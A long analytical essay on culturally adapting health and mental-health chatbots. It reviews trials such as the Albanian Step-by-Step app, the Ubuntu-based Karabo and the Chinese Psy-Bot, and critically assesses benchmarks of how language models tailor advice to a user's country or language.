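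Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose in *Position* that AI systems can adapt their language and conventions and respect many different values, but not at the expense of competence, accuracy, honesty or lawfulness. This rule settles some cases. Under it, ASHABot, a chatbot for Indian health workers, is right to reject questions about revealing a baby's sex before birth, which is illegal in India. In the Lahore workshops, ChatGPT once answered a question about "filthy blood" staying in the body by advising a doctor's visit if it did. That answer fails on accuracy because it treated a myth as a medical possibility.

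However, a chatbot can acknowledge local beliefs and still be accurate. One user in Lahore asked whether her dental medicine was "warm", meaning whether it had a heating quality that might increase her bleeding. The chatbot took the word literally and said that medicines aren't warm. It could have acknowledged what she meant and then explained which drugs affect clotting.

The proposed limit gives less guidance on modesty, because keeping quiet about periods is neither false nor illegal. A chatbot can let each woman decide how discreet it should be, though her family may still not respect her choice.

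The question about hospital birth in the Indian study concerns a mother who wants to give birth in a hospital but whose family objects. A chatbot that tailors its answer to respect the family's role in decisions could end up siding with them against her. Telling users what other people do carries a similar risk, even when the information is true. Wadhwa and colleagues cite experiments in India and Colombia in which messages about common practice often had no effect or backfired, because few people were doing what the campaign recommended. If most ASHAs in an area stop counselling when a family refuses, a chatbot that tells them this will make giving up seem normal.

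Designers may not notice when this happens. The teams that Dennison and colleagues studied worked hard to ensure accuracy and prevent obvious dangers, but lacked the time and resources to look for subtler biases involving culture, caste and identity.

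## Mental health programmes adapted to how a community explains distress

How people explain their distress affects whether they look for help. Someone who thinks fate has sent their low mood, rather than seeing it as an illness that treatment might cure, may see nothing to treat. In one study, Albanian-speaking immigrants in Switzerland described suffering as a normal part of life, given by God or fate ("fati"), which a person has to bear with endurance ("durim").

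In *Effect of Cultural Adaptation of a Smartphone-Based Self-Help Programme on Its Acceptability*, Heim, Burchert and colleagues (2024) built these beliefs into a self-help app and compared it with a version that had only surface changes. The trial largely failed, but it still matters because randomised comparisons of the two kinds of tailoring are rare. The results apply to chatbots only indirectly, since the app follows a script and can't hold a conversation.

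### What the deep version changed

The app is an Albanian version of Step-by-Step, a programme for depression that the World Health Organization developed with partners in Lebanon, Germany and Switzerland. An illustrated character tells the story of his recovery, and an illustrated doctor teaches exercises such as planning activities and managing stress. Users work through an introduction and five sessions.

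Both groups received the programme in Albanian. The researchers prepared the surface version by asking users to comment on the text, pictures and exercises. They based the deep version on the study of immigrants' beliefs and added the community's own expressions for distress. They also wrote an exercise that explained the treatment in a way that fitted beliefs about fate, and a goal-setting task about what the user's family or community might gain from the programme.

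These changes meet Resnicow's strict definition of deep structure, because a belief that suffering must be endured is a reason not to seek help. In an invented example, the surface version opens with "You can learn skills that will help you feel better." A user who thinks that God sent the suffering may find this irrelevant. A deep version could say, "You may feel that this was given to you and that you have to bear it. These exercises may make it easier to bear, and leave you more strength for your family."

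The researchers intended the Albanian exercise to weaken the belief that health depends on destiny, and they expected this change to lead to better results. They based the exercise on a web programme for Turkish immigrants in Germany, which in a pilot study had weakened the same belief and raised people's motivation for therapy.

### What happened to the 222 participants

The trial enrolled 222 adults in Switzerland and Germany who reported raised distress.

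| Stage | Surface version (112 people) | Deep version (110 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the opening questionnaires | 47 (42%) | 50 (45%) |
| Finished the introduction | 24 (21%) | 23 (21%) |
| Finished three sessions | 5 (4.5%) | 6 (5.5%) |
| Finished all five sessions | 4 (3.6%) | 5 (4.5%) |
| Answered the questionnaires after six weeks | 9 (8%) | 9 (8%) |

The researchers wanted 320 people to finish the opening questionnaires, but only 97 did. They ended the trial early, after the budget ran out in July 2021, and did not compare the two groups' symptoms because only 18 people had answered the later questionnaires.

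The numbers are too small to conclude from completion rates of 4.5% and 5.5% that the two versions work equally well. The 95% interval for the ratio between the rates runs from about 0.4 to 3.9, so the deep version might have cut completion by more than half or nearly quadrupled it. The trial has no result for depression.

The percentages also include many people who never saw either version. The software assigned people to a group before they filled in the opening questionnaires, and 125 of the 222 left while answering them. Among the 97 who reached the introduction, where the researchers had made most of the deep changes, 51% of the surface group and 46% of the deep group finished it. This comparison is fairer, but the difference between the groups is uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction.

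The trial rules out a large improvement, because even at the top of its 95% interval, only about 11% of people given the deep version would finish three sessions.

### Why people left

Of the 125 people who dropped out during the questionnaires, 80 did so during the first one, a standard list of 25 questions about psychological distress. The app used the community's own words for suffering, but participants had to complete the standard list first. Heim and colleagues suggest that the unadapted questions and the stigma around mental illness may have put people off. They add that the same questionnaires are used worldwide, so the questions can't fully explain the dropout.

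Human contact may affect dropout more than the text does. In two trials of Step-by-Step in Lebanon, trained helpers phoned or messaged each participant every week for up to 15 minutes. Of the Lebanese participants, 65% dropped out, as did 46% of the Syrian refugees, compared with 92% of the Albanian speakers, whose helpers only answered questions. The Lebanese version was adapted in much the same way as the Albanian surface version. The populations differ in many ways, but weekly contact is a more likely explanation for such a large gap than anything in the text.

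Recruitment was also difficult, as people can approve of a culturally adapted programme without wanting to use it. The team's social media posts reached up to 23,000 views, and its events for Albanian associations drew praise and interest. But of the 145 people who said how they had heard about the study, only one named an information event.

### Immigrants' children

Heim and colleagues also think their adaptation may have narrowed the app's audience. The app was available only in Albanian, and they had found large differences in beliefs between immigrants and their children. About a quarter of the participants who described their background (37 of 145) were born in Switzerland or Germany. They speculate that a German or French version would have attracted more of this second generation.

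People who share a language may still explain distress differently. A woman who grew up in Zurich may speak Albanian with her parents but explain her low mood much as her Swiss friends do. She might feel that an exercise about fate was designed for her grandmother's generation. The exercise would suit older immigrants better, but they may be less used to looking after their health through an app, which is another of the researchers' explanations. The team had planned to test whether deep tailoring helped most among people who had kept closer to Albanian culture, but too few participants stayed in the study to do so.

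A chatbot could ask each user what they think is causing their distress, but it would have to ask early, because most people in this trial dropped out before the first session.

### Reviews of adapted therapy

Adapted therapy appears much more effective in the wider literature. *A Meta-Analysis of Cultural Adaptations of Psychological Interventions* (Hall, Ibaraki and colleagues, 2016) pooled 78 studies with 13,998 participants, 95% of whom were not European American. People who received an adapted programme had better mental health afterwards than people in the comparison groups (g = 0.67). Some of those groups received no treatment, so this figure partly measures the benefit of having any therapy.

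In a smaller set of studies that compared an adapted programme with the unadapted version of the same programme, the adapted version had an advantage of 0.52, roughly twice the average effect that Huang and Shen found for cancer messages.

This comparison is probably the best evidence that adaptation improves therapy, because both groups received the same basic treatment, but it can't show which changes helped. Hall and colleagues classified the adaptations by language, by whether therapists shared their clients' ethnicity, and by whether the team had modified an existing therapy or built one within the culture, but not by whether they were surface or deep. In studies outside the United States, a translation alone could count as an adaptation, and translation makes therapy accessible to a client who speaks little English. Therapists who have spent months adapting a treatment may also deliver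 it with more conviction than the original.

Hall and colleagues list 11 earlier meta-analyses, whose estimates of the benefit of adapted therapy ranged from almost no effect to a large one. They also point out that an advantage for adapted therapy doesn't mean ordinary therapy fails with ethnic minorities, and that every change risks removing something that made the original therapy effective.

*Cultural Adaptations of Healthcare Interventions* (Breckin, Sattar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a synthesis by Gonzales and colleagues of programmes for young people, in which those with surface changes did no better than control groups. Gonzales and colleagues argued that deep changes may be necessary when a programme fits a culture poorly.

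The hypothesis that deep changes succeed where surface changes fail is reasonable, but the failure of surface changes isn't evidence for it. If the control groups received the original programme, the surface changes added nothing to it. If they received no programme, the adapted programme as a whole had no effect, and the original might have had none either. Gonzales and colleagues were also writing about prevention, where there is less to improve because most participants aren't ill. In Hall's meta-analysis, the effect size was 0.25 for prevention and 0.76 for treatment.

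The Albanian trial doesn't contradict any of these reviews, because it was too small. With nine people left in each group, it would have had less than a one in five chance of detecting an advantage of 0.52 for deep tailoring over surface tailoring. The real advantage is probably smaller, since Hall's figure of 0.52 compares adapted programmes with unadapted ones.

### An overview of mental health chatbots, and its sources

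Researchers have barely begun to study these questions in chatbots. *AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots in Africa* (Lebese and Tsibolane, 2026) reviews 52 studies of mental health chatbots published between 2017 and 2025. Only about a quarter of the studies explicitly adapted the chatbot to a culture, most of the chatbots worked only in English, and just one study took place in Africa.

Lebese and Tsibolane call cultural adaptation "a prerequisite for effectiveness", but their sources don't support so strong a claim. For example, they say that programmes for Quechua-speaking adolescents in Peru demonstrated the importance of designing with the community. The paper they cite, *Development and Pilot-Testing of an Optimized Conversational Agent or "Chatbot"* (Galea, Vasquez and colleagues, 2024), is a study plan with no results. It concerns adolescents with HIV in Lima and never mentions Quechua.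 Galea and colleagues did plan to have a youth board review each draft of the chatbot, but they planned to test the result on only 50 adolescents, with no comparison group.

Other claims are just as hard to trace. Lebese and Tsibolane cite two reviews for the single African study. They cite a review of what keeps patients engaged and another on AI and LGBTQ people for the claim about effectiveness. The paper doesn't list the 52 studies, so readers have to ask for the list to check the counts.

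The paper later puts the idea more cautiously, as a proposition for others to test, which describes the evidence more fairly. It proposes that chatbots that draw on indigenous values will earn more engagement and trust than culturally neutral ones.

### Karabo, a chatbot based on Ubuntu

Forane and colleagues built a chatbot of this kind for South Africa. It combines cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits, with Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person's wellbeing depends on their ties to others. The chatbot introduces itself as Karabo, a familiar name in many South African communities.

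The changes to two techniques count as deep tailoring because they alter the advice itself. Behavioural activation encourages people with depression to take up rewarding activities again. Standard suggestions might be exercise, a diary or a hobby, while those in the Ubuntu version are time with family, community events or prayer. Cognitive restructuring teaches people to question their negative thoughts. The standard question is what evidence supports the thought, and the Ubuntu version adds the question of how the person's family might see the situation.

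To teach the model these habits, the team took 5,711 short exchanges from an artificial set of CBT conversations and had an older GPT model rewrite the counsellor's lines in five steps:

1. Add Ubuntu principles.
2. Simplify the English.
3. Replace clinical words such as "depression" with everyday ones such as "tired" or "discouraged".
4. Add Bible verses where they might comfort the client.
5. Add a proverb from a list of 100 African proverbs, where one fits.

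Forane and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on the result. They acknowledge that the method's weakness is that it relied on a model trained mostly on Western text to determine what Ubuntu sounds like.

The third step also has a drawback. Everyday words may carry less stigma, but someone who has learned only that they are "discouraged" may find it harder to tell a nurse what is wrong or to realise that treatment exists.

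### When scripture is a surface change

Forane and colleagues list spiritual elements as surface changes, along with the chatbot's name and its simple English, although most definitions class religious belief as deep. Their choice makes sense for the fourth step, because the model adds a verse to a reply that is already complete, and removing the verse would leave the advice unchanged. Suggesting prayer as an activity is different because it replaces the hobby or exercise, and they count it as part of the adapted therapy.

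The chatbot's instructions also let it assume, where appropriate, that the user is Christian, because most South Africans are. Three psychologists who reviewed samples of the rewritten conversations rated these faith-based changes lowest, at an average of 2.36 out of 5, compared with 3.82 for the first three steps together and 3.86 for the proverbs. One commented that they would "generally not incorporate religious comments within psychological practice".

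Forane and colleagues attribute the low rating to the secular habits of Western psychology and treat it as further support for their approach. This is unconvincing, partly because they describe two of the three psychologists as grounded in African psychology. Their reasoning also means that no rating could have counted against the approach. Their practical suggestion to let users switch religious content on or off is better.

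### How Karabo answered

No real users have tested Karabo. Forane and colleagues worked with a senior psychologist to write nine case studies in which people describe symptoms of depression or anxiety as South Africans might. They used these to start conversations with the chatbot, and a program scored its replies for naturalness, clarity and coherence. Most scores were high, but a fluent reply with no cultural content could have scored just as well. The researchers checked the therapy and the cultural content by reading the conversations themselves, and they report no comparison with answers from an ordinary GPT-4o-mini.

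The conversations are more informative than the scores. In the first case, an eldest child who supports the family says that prayer used to help, "but now I feel like God doesn't hear me anymore". This case was meant to test spirituality, yet Karabo never mentions God or prayer. It repeatedly suggests talking to someone the user trusts, as almost any chatbot would.

Karabo responded better when a user's faith could help with the problem. When one user thought of reading the Bible as a way to relax, Karabo encouraged the idea. Another user felt out of place as a new church leader, and Karabo quoted the passage in Corinthians about one body with many parts. The passage suits the problem because it gives the user a reason to think that an unusual member still belongs.

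In another case, a user feared being cast out by the family for choosing a different path. Karabo replied that it is important to do what makes you happy, even if others want something else. Forane and colleagues consider this too individualistic and suggest opening with "Your family values you, even if they don't always express it clearly." But a chatbot can't know that, and if the family really is about to throw the user out, the more communal answer is false and possibly dangerous. Karabo could respect the importance of family by asking what had happened and whether a relative might take the user's side.

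### A therapy chatbot for Chinese students

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot called Psy-Bot with real users in *Effect of a Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based AI Chatbot on Depression and Loneliness*. They randomly assigned 100 university students in China to use it for a week or join a waiting list. Psy-Bot offered one 20- to 30-minute CBT session a day. About 90% of its replies came from scripts or templates, so it was closer to the Albanian app than to ChatGPT.

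The team adapted Psy-Bot after consulting three experts on mental health in China and holding focus groups with ten students. In China, a person's mental illness can damage the whole family's reputation, or "face", and people often describe distress as a physical complaint. Psy-Bot therefore addressed users' worries that asking for help would make them lose face. It also appealed to family harmony, approached feelings indirectly and used Chinese idioms.

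By the end of the week, depression and loneliness had fallen among students who used the chatbot, compared with those on the waiting list (d = 0.71 and 0.60), but anxiety had not changed significantly. Wang and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that Chinese students may regard anxiety as a normal part of academic success. If so, the chatbot was not adapted to one of the ways the community explains distress, although a week may also have been too short to reduce anxiety.

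The trial can't show whether the cultural adaptation helped, because no group used an unadapted version. Students with the chatbot received CBT, daily attention and a reason to expect improvement, and any of these could have reduced their depression. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which Woebot, an English-language therapy chatbot, reduced depression in young adults. They also acknowledge that people on a waiting list may put off doing anything about their problems, which would make the treatment look more effective.

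One of the seven sessions was about money worries, and students under more financial stress seemed to benefit more. This might mean that tailoring to people's circumstances works, but the evidence is weak. The test of whether the chatbot's effect on depression depended on financial stress fell just short of significance (p = .06). Students with money worries also tended to be more depressed, so they had more room to improve.

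Of the 50 students given the chatbot, 47 finished all seven sessions, whereas only six of the 110 people given the deep Albanian version finished three. Both programmes had deep adaptations, so the difference must have other causes. The students were paid for completing the study, had passed a screening interview and had to continue for only a week. Wang and colleagues expect fewer people to finish without payment.

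A better trial would give every student a chatbot in Chinese, with the same CBT exercises and sessions of equal length. One version would be a plain translation, and the other would add the material on face and family. If the adaptation had the advantage of 0.52 standard deviations that Hall found in therapy, the trial would need about 120 students to finish to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The researchers would have to enrol about 135 students if dropout were like Wang's, or about 1,500 if it were like Heim's.

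## What general-purpose language models change when told a user's culture

A designer can tailor a general-purpose language model with one sentence, such as "The user is from India." The hurricane chatbot used much the same method with race. Current models appear to change both their wording, perhaps by adding a Hindi greeting, and their advice. But the new advice reflects the model's rough generalizations about the country, which are often inaccurate and a poor guide to the person asking.

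### Five ways to tailor a model

| Method | Surface cues it can change | Deep cues it can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label in the system prompt | Names, greetings, slang, foods | Values and norms that the model associates with the group | It may bring in a stereotype |
| The language of the conversation | Language, forms of address | Perhaps some values, but unpredictably | People who share a language may not share a culture |
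| Documents written by the community | Local terms and place names | Beliefs, history, religious rules and their exemptions | Somebody has to write them, and the software has to find the right one |
| Further training | Vocabulary, spelling, grammar, tone | Whatever values the training examples contain | It is expensive and can't be redone for each user |
| The user's own stated preferences | The language and formality the user wants | The user's own beliefs, duties and family situation | It takes questions, which some users won't want to answer |

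The software can search a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and add them to the prompt. These passages could contain things the model is unlikely to have learned, such as why people in one neighbourhood avoid a certain clinic.

The results of further training depend on where the examples come from. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) describes three sources: survey answers, question-and-answer pairs written for the purpose, and model responses that people have rated. Turning a survey into training examples can erase disagreement within a country, much as AI-written personas hide differences within a group.

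A chatbot can also learn from earlier conversations instead of asking. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026), six open models interacted repeatedly in simulations of five cultures. A memory helped them work out unstated norms, particularly when they updated it after each session rather than after every turn. Smaller models sometimes inferred a norm correctly but didn't act on it.

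### The same dilemma from ten countries

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas that people might really ask about, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or leave a degree that one's parents chose. Some prompts were in English and others in a local language, with or without a label such as "I am from India". Two other language models scored the answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

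Based on the published figures, average scores were about 4.2 for Germany, 3.9 for Nigeria, 3.7 for Japan and 3.0 for India. The dilemmas were the same, so the country and language seem to have changed the advice as well as its wording. But the ranking doesn't match the study's benchmark, the World Values Survey, in which Japan was the most individualist of the ten countries and Nigeria the least.

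Jeripity Venkata concludes that the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than people in these countries. This figure is hard to interpret. The study puts the survey answers on the same five-point scale as the advice, and China scores exactly 1 on authority while Mexico scores exactly 5. If 1 and 5 were the ends of the survey's own scale, as the paper states, everyone surveyed in China would have had to give the same extreme answer. The numbers more likely show where each country stands relative to others, so subtracting them from a judge's score doesn't measure a gap in values.

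The scores may also be biased. The judges were given each user's country, so they could have scored the same advice as more collectivist when the user was Indian. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), an automated judge rated answers about Igbo culture as significantly more accurate and richer in cultural detail than native experts did.

In the study's cleanest comparison, where both prompts named the country, using the local language instead of English made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist (by 0.14 points) and Gemini's slightly more individualist (also by 0.14). GPT-5.4's advice did not change significantly. Switching a chatbot to Hindi to make its values more Indian could therefore have the opposite effect.

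### What models know about a country's norms

Researchers also measure deep adaptation by giving models the surveys that social scientists give to people. According to Jeripity Venkata, Cao and colleagues gave ChatGPT Hofstede's questionnaire in five languages in 2023 and found it highly individualist in all of them.

Newer models do respond to an assigned nationality. *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) gave the current version of that questionnaire to JEV, a model that returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text, and assigned it matched Saudi and American personas. The personas' answers differed in broadly the right direction, covering 87% of the expected gap in English and 62% in Arabic. However, they reversed the difference in long-term orientation, which is roughly whether a society plans for the future or keeps to tradition. This error was consistent because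 the model's answers were almost perfectly repeatable.

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) compared language models' estimates with ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. Participants had rated how appropriate 15 behaviours were in each of ten situations, and the researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings.

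All four models made societies look too similar. Their estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For the average scenario, the correlation between the estimates and the real ratings was 0.23 to 0.33, so the estimates explained at most about a tenth of the variation. The models did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar.

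Prompting in local languages helped a little. But Algerians and Saudis answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, and none of the models reproduced that difference, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

When the researchers named no society, each model's ratings were closest, or in one case second closest, to its own estimates for the United States, but not especially close to Americans' own answers. A chatbot that isn't told the user's culture may therefore default to the model's idea of America, which would make "neutral" advice as culturally specific as Zhao and colleagues suspected it was in the hurricane experiment.

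### What a NormAd score measures in 2026

Other tests cover customs directly. CulturalBench uses multiple-choice questions about cultural knowledge, while NormAd has 2,615 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. For each story, the model must judge whether someone's behaviour is acceptable, unacceptable or neither, given a specific rule, a general value with the country's name, or only the country's name. In an invented example, a guest finishes everything on the plate. The rule might be "Guests should leave a little food on the plate", and the value "Show your host that you have had enough".

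Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, report these scores for two recent models:

| What the prompt contains | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The specific rule | 89.5% | 92.8% |
| The country and a general value | 62.6% | 71.5% |
| The country only | 55.9% | 65.3% |

Much of the drop in the bottom row comes from the test itself, so the row is weak evidence that models know little about countries. For 30.5% of the stories, the right answer is "neither" because the story's rule comes from a different part of the world and doesn't apply. A prompt that contains only a country leaves out that rule, so the model can't identify it as irrelevant. Gemini got all of these stories wrong, which capped its score at 69.5%. It must have answered about 94% of the rest correctly.

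Singh and colleagues therefore tested separately whether a model could tell that a norm applied and whether it could tell that someone had followed it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini scored 0.88 on telling that someone had followed the norm. It scored only 0.15 on telling that the norm applied when the prompt gave just the country, but 0.81 when the prompt included the rule.

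A model can do much more with a written rule than with a country's name, which is a good argument for using community documents. But a real chatbot has to find the rule, which the test supplies. Using small models to save money also carries a risk, because the five small models in the study often answered that a norm didn't apply when someone had broken it.

### Why a good score is not good advice

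A model can classify norms well and still give bad guidance about them. *ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 21 models could distinguish universal norms, like the ban on torture, from culture-specific ones, like the Chinese custom of not standing chopsticks upright in rice. The models then assessed plausible but false statements about the same norms, such as ones that attributed a custom to the wrong country.

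Six models classified at least 97% of the norms correctly but gave "harmful" responses to 40% to 42% of the statements. A response counted as harmful if it accepted the error in the statement or replaced it with another error. GPT-4.1 classified only 77% of the norms correctly but gave fewer harmful responses (38%). Across all the models, the correlation between the two measures was 0.09. Because there were so few models, the 95% interval is wide (about −0.36 to 0.50), and a moderate relationship is still possible.

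"Harmful" is also a strong word for some of these responses, since a statement that presents a universal norm as Japanese may be misleading without being false about Japan. And assessing a statement isn't the same as advising someone, so even a perfect score here would be little evidence of how well a model gives advice.

Judging a chatbot by how closely it matches a survey average can reward bad advice. In one of Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas, someone has had severe anxiety for almost a year. A doctor has recommended therapy, but the family says it would bring shame. The study compares the model's answer with how important religion is in the user's country, and Nigeria scores 1.09 out of 5, which counts as almost fully collectivist. To match that score, a chatbot would have to side almost entirely with the family against the doctor. Nigerians in the survey answered a question about religion,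 not about this case, so most of them might not want the chatbot to do that.

People who ask for advice may also differ from the average in ways that affect which advice suits them. Someone content with an arranged marriage has less reason to ask a chatbot about it. The user in the study's dilemma has already told their family that they feel no connection with the person they are supposed to marry. The benchmark for that question is a national average for attitudes to divorce, and a chatbot can't infer from that average how much weight this user gives to the family's hopes.

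### When models and users adapt their words to each other

Wording is easier to measure than values. Chang and Wang, in *Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry*, analysed 8,011 conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. They sorted words into categories such as pronouns, emotion and obligation, then compared how often each side used them. If U and C are the shares of the user's and the chatbot's words that belong to a category, their similarity is

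1 − |U − C| / (U + C).

For example, if pronouns make up 4% of the user's words and 6% of the chatbot's, the score is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, where 1 means equal use.

They also tested whether one side's word use predicted the other's next choice of words. The chatbot's words followed the user's in 72% of word categories for users from the most individualist quarter of countries, and in 64% for those from the most collectivist quarter. Users' words followed the chatbot's in 33% of categories in the individualist group and 37% in the collectivist group, a difference that could easily be chance. In both groups, the models seemed to adapt to the users more than the users adapted to them.

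Some of this may be ordinary conversation. If you write about your mother, a sensible reply will include family words, whatever your culture. The percentages also count statistically significant results, which are easier to get for groups with more data.

Chang and Wang also conclude that the two sides grow more alike as they talk. Their main evidence is that similarity rose faster than average in 58 of 98 categories. But some categories will always be above average, even if overall similarity is falling. The conversations were also short, averaging between three and four exchanges. The study didn't measure trust or whether the advice suited the user, so it can't show that matching someone's words amounts to understanding them.

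### New dialect, same assumptions

A model can change its dialect thoroughly while keeping the same cultural assumptions. In *DialectLLM* (2026), Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues worked with native linguists to rewrite American conversations in eight other kinds of English, including Irish, Nigerian and Indian. The rewriting changed vocabulary, spelling and grammar. In the Irish version, a "linen closet" became a "hot press".

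The linguists also marked which dialect features a chatbot should use and which it should only understand. For some dialects, they thought a chatbot should avoid up to 90% of the grammatical features in a standard reference database. Speakers of six dialects later compared replies that followed these limits with replies written the way users speak. They preferred the restrained replies in 81% of pairs and the others in only 4%. This supports the distinction between understanding a dialect and speaking it, and may help explain why many people disliked the agent that used African American English in Basoah's experiment.

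In pilot tests by Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, language models that tried to adapt the content added exaggerated stereotypes or American assumptions, so the team deliberately left it unchanged. They acknowledge as a limitation that the finished text still contains American cultural assumptions. For example, a conversation about planning a wedding could use Nigerian vocabulary but keep American assumptions about who is invited.

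Training on these conversations raised one small model's accuracy at identifying six English dialects in real texts from 39% to 58%. But it can't teach a model anything about Nigerian families that isn't in the conversations.

Even surface changes need some cultural knowledge. According to *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026), models that adapted maths problems for other cultures changed almost only surface details, and sometimes combined details that don't belong together. A child can still solve a problem about Easter eggs at Eid, but may doubt that the writer knows much about Eid.

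### Deliberating with American and Latin American participants

*AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans* (Villanueva, Bobinac and colleagues, 2025) tested cultural tailoring in live conversations with 316 people from the United States and 289 from Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Nicaragua. Each participant discussed a contested issue, such as abortion or genetically modified crops, with a chatbot based on Meta's Llama model. The chatbot used English, Spanish or Portuguese, depending on the participant's country.

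The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the three chatbots: two deliberators and a stubborn control. The aligned deliberator presented the arguments that different people in the participant's country make for and against the issue. The non-aligned deliberator also presented several sides but did not represent that country.

Participants reacted to each reply with an emoji and tagged some replies with labels such as "disrespectful" or "culturally knowledgeable". They answered questions about intercultural empathy before and after the conversation.

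The benefit for Americans was small and indirect. Those who used the non-aligned deliberator reacted more positively than those who used a stubborn chatbot, and people who reacted more positively reported more empathy (indirect effect b = 0.038). Satisfaction with the chatbot showed a similar indirect effect (b = 0.053). As with perceived tailoring in the hurricane experiment, the researchers didn't assign people's feelings, so the link between those feelings and empathy is a correlation. Almost any pleasant partner might also have done better than the stubborn chatbot. Since these Americans used the non-aligned version, cultural alignment probably doesn't explain the benefit.

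Neither route was significant for Latin Americans. The difference between their estimate for positive emotion (0.013) and the Americans' could easily be due to chance (p ≈ .25, calculated from the published figures), but the difference for satisfaction is clearer.

Villanueva and colleagues think the Latin Americans saw no benefit because the model had too little knowledge of their countries. They were more likely than Americans to call it culturally unknowledgeable, and they tagged replies as disrespectful more often whichever chatbot they used (p = .043). A Brazilian complained about a "lack of knowledge" and compared the chatbot's writing to an essay for the national school exam. The researchers point out that only about 5% of the model's training data was not in English.

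Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary how much the model knew. Llama may simply write less well in Spanish and Portuguese. One Colombian wanted more about farmers' incomes and access to markets, but that complaint could be about shallow answers as much as culture. People from different countries may also use ratings differently. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of a satisfaction scale while Americans readily gave high scores.

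To test the explanation, researchers could give half of the Latin American participants the same chatbot with documents about the local debate, written by people who live there. If the missing knowledge was the problem, those participants should gain more empathy than the rest.

### The case for testing culture in conversation

A questionnaire given to the model would not have revealed the Latin Americans' complaints. Oh, Cha and colleagues argue that most cultural tests treat culture as trivia or fixed opinions and miss how people actually talk to a chatbot. One Korean user, for example, thought of ChatGPT as an assistant and felt slightly offended when it began to use informal speech. Even a factually correct reply can misjudge the chatbot's relationship with the user. Oh, Cha and colleagues also cite evidence that irrelevant changes to a prompt's style can shift a model's survey answers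 as much as naming a culture does.

One recommendation is to study how people from different backgrounds make requests, take turns and recover from misunderstandings, and to let the affected communities help decide what counts as a good answer. Such studies are slow, and developers may have replaced the model by the time the results appear, whereas a benchmark can test a new model within hours. It makes sense to use benchmarks to reject models that lack basic knowledge, then test the actual service with its intended users.

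A country label is also useful when the answer depends on where the user lives. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) studied 37,845 conversations for *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* and found that those about Australia often involved local laws, regulators, schools and public services. A tenant in Sydney who asks about a rent increase needs an answer based on Australian law, whatever her values are.

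The cultural label is riskier when the question is about how to live. In the study of personal dilemmas, the user with anxiety writes "I feel I genuinely need help" in every country's version. A chatbot can reasonably use the country to suggest available services or ask how the family might react. But if it recommends therapy to a German user and patience to an Indian user, it gives more weight to the user's country than to what the user wrote.
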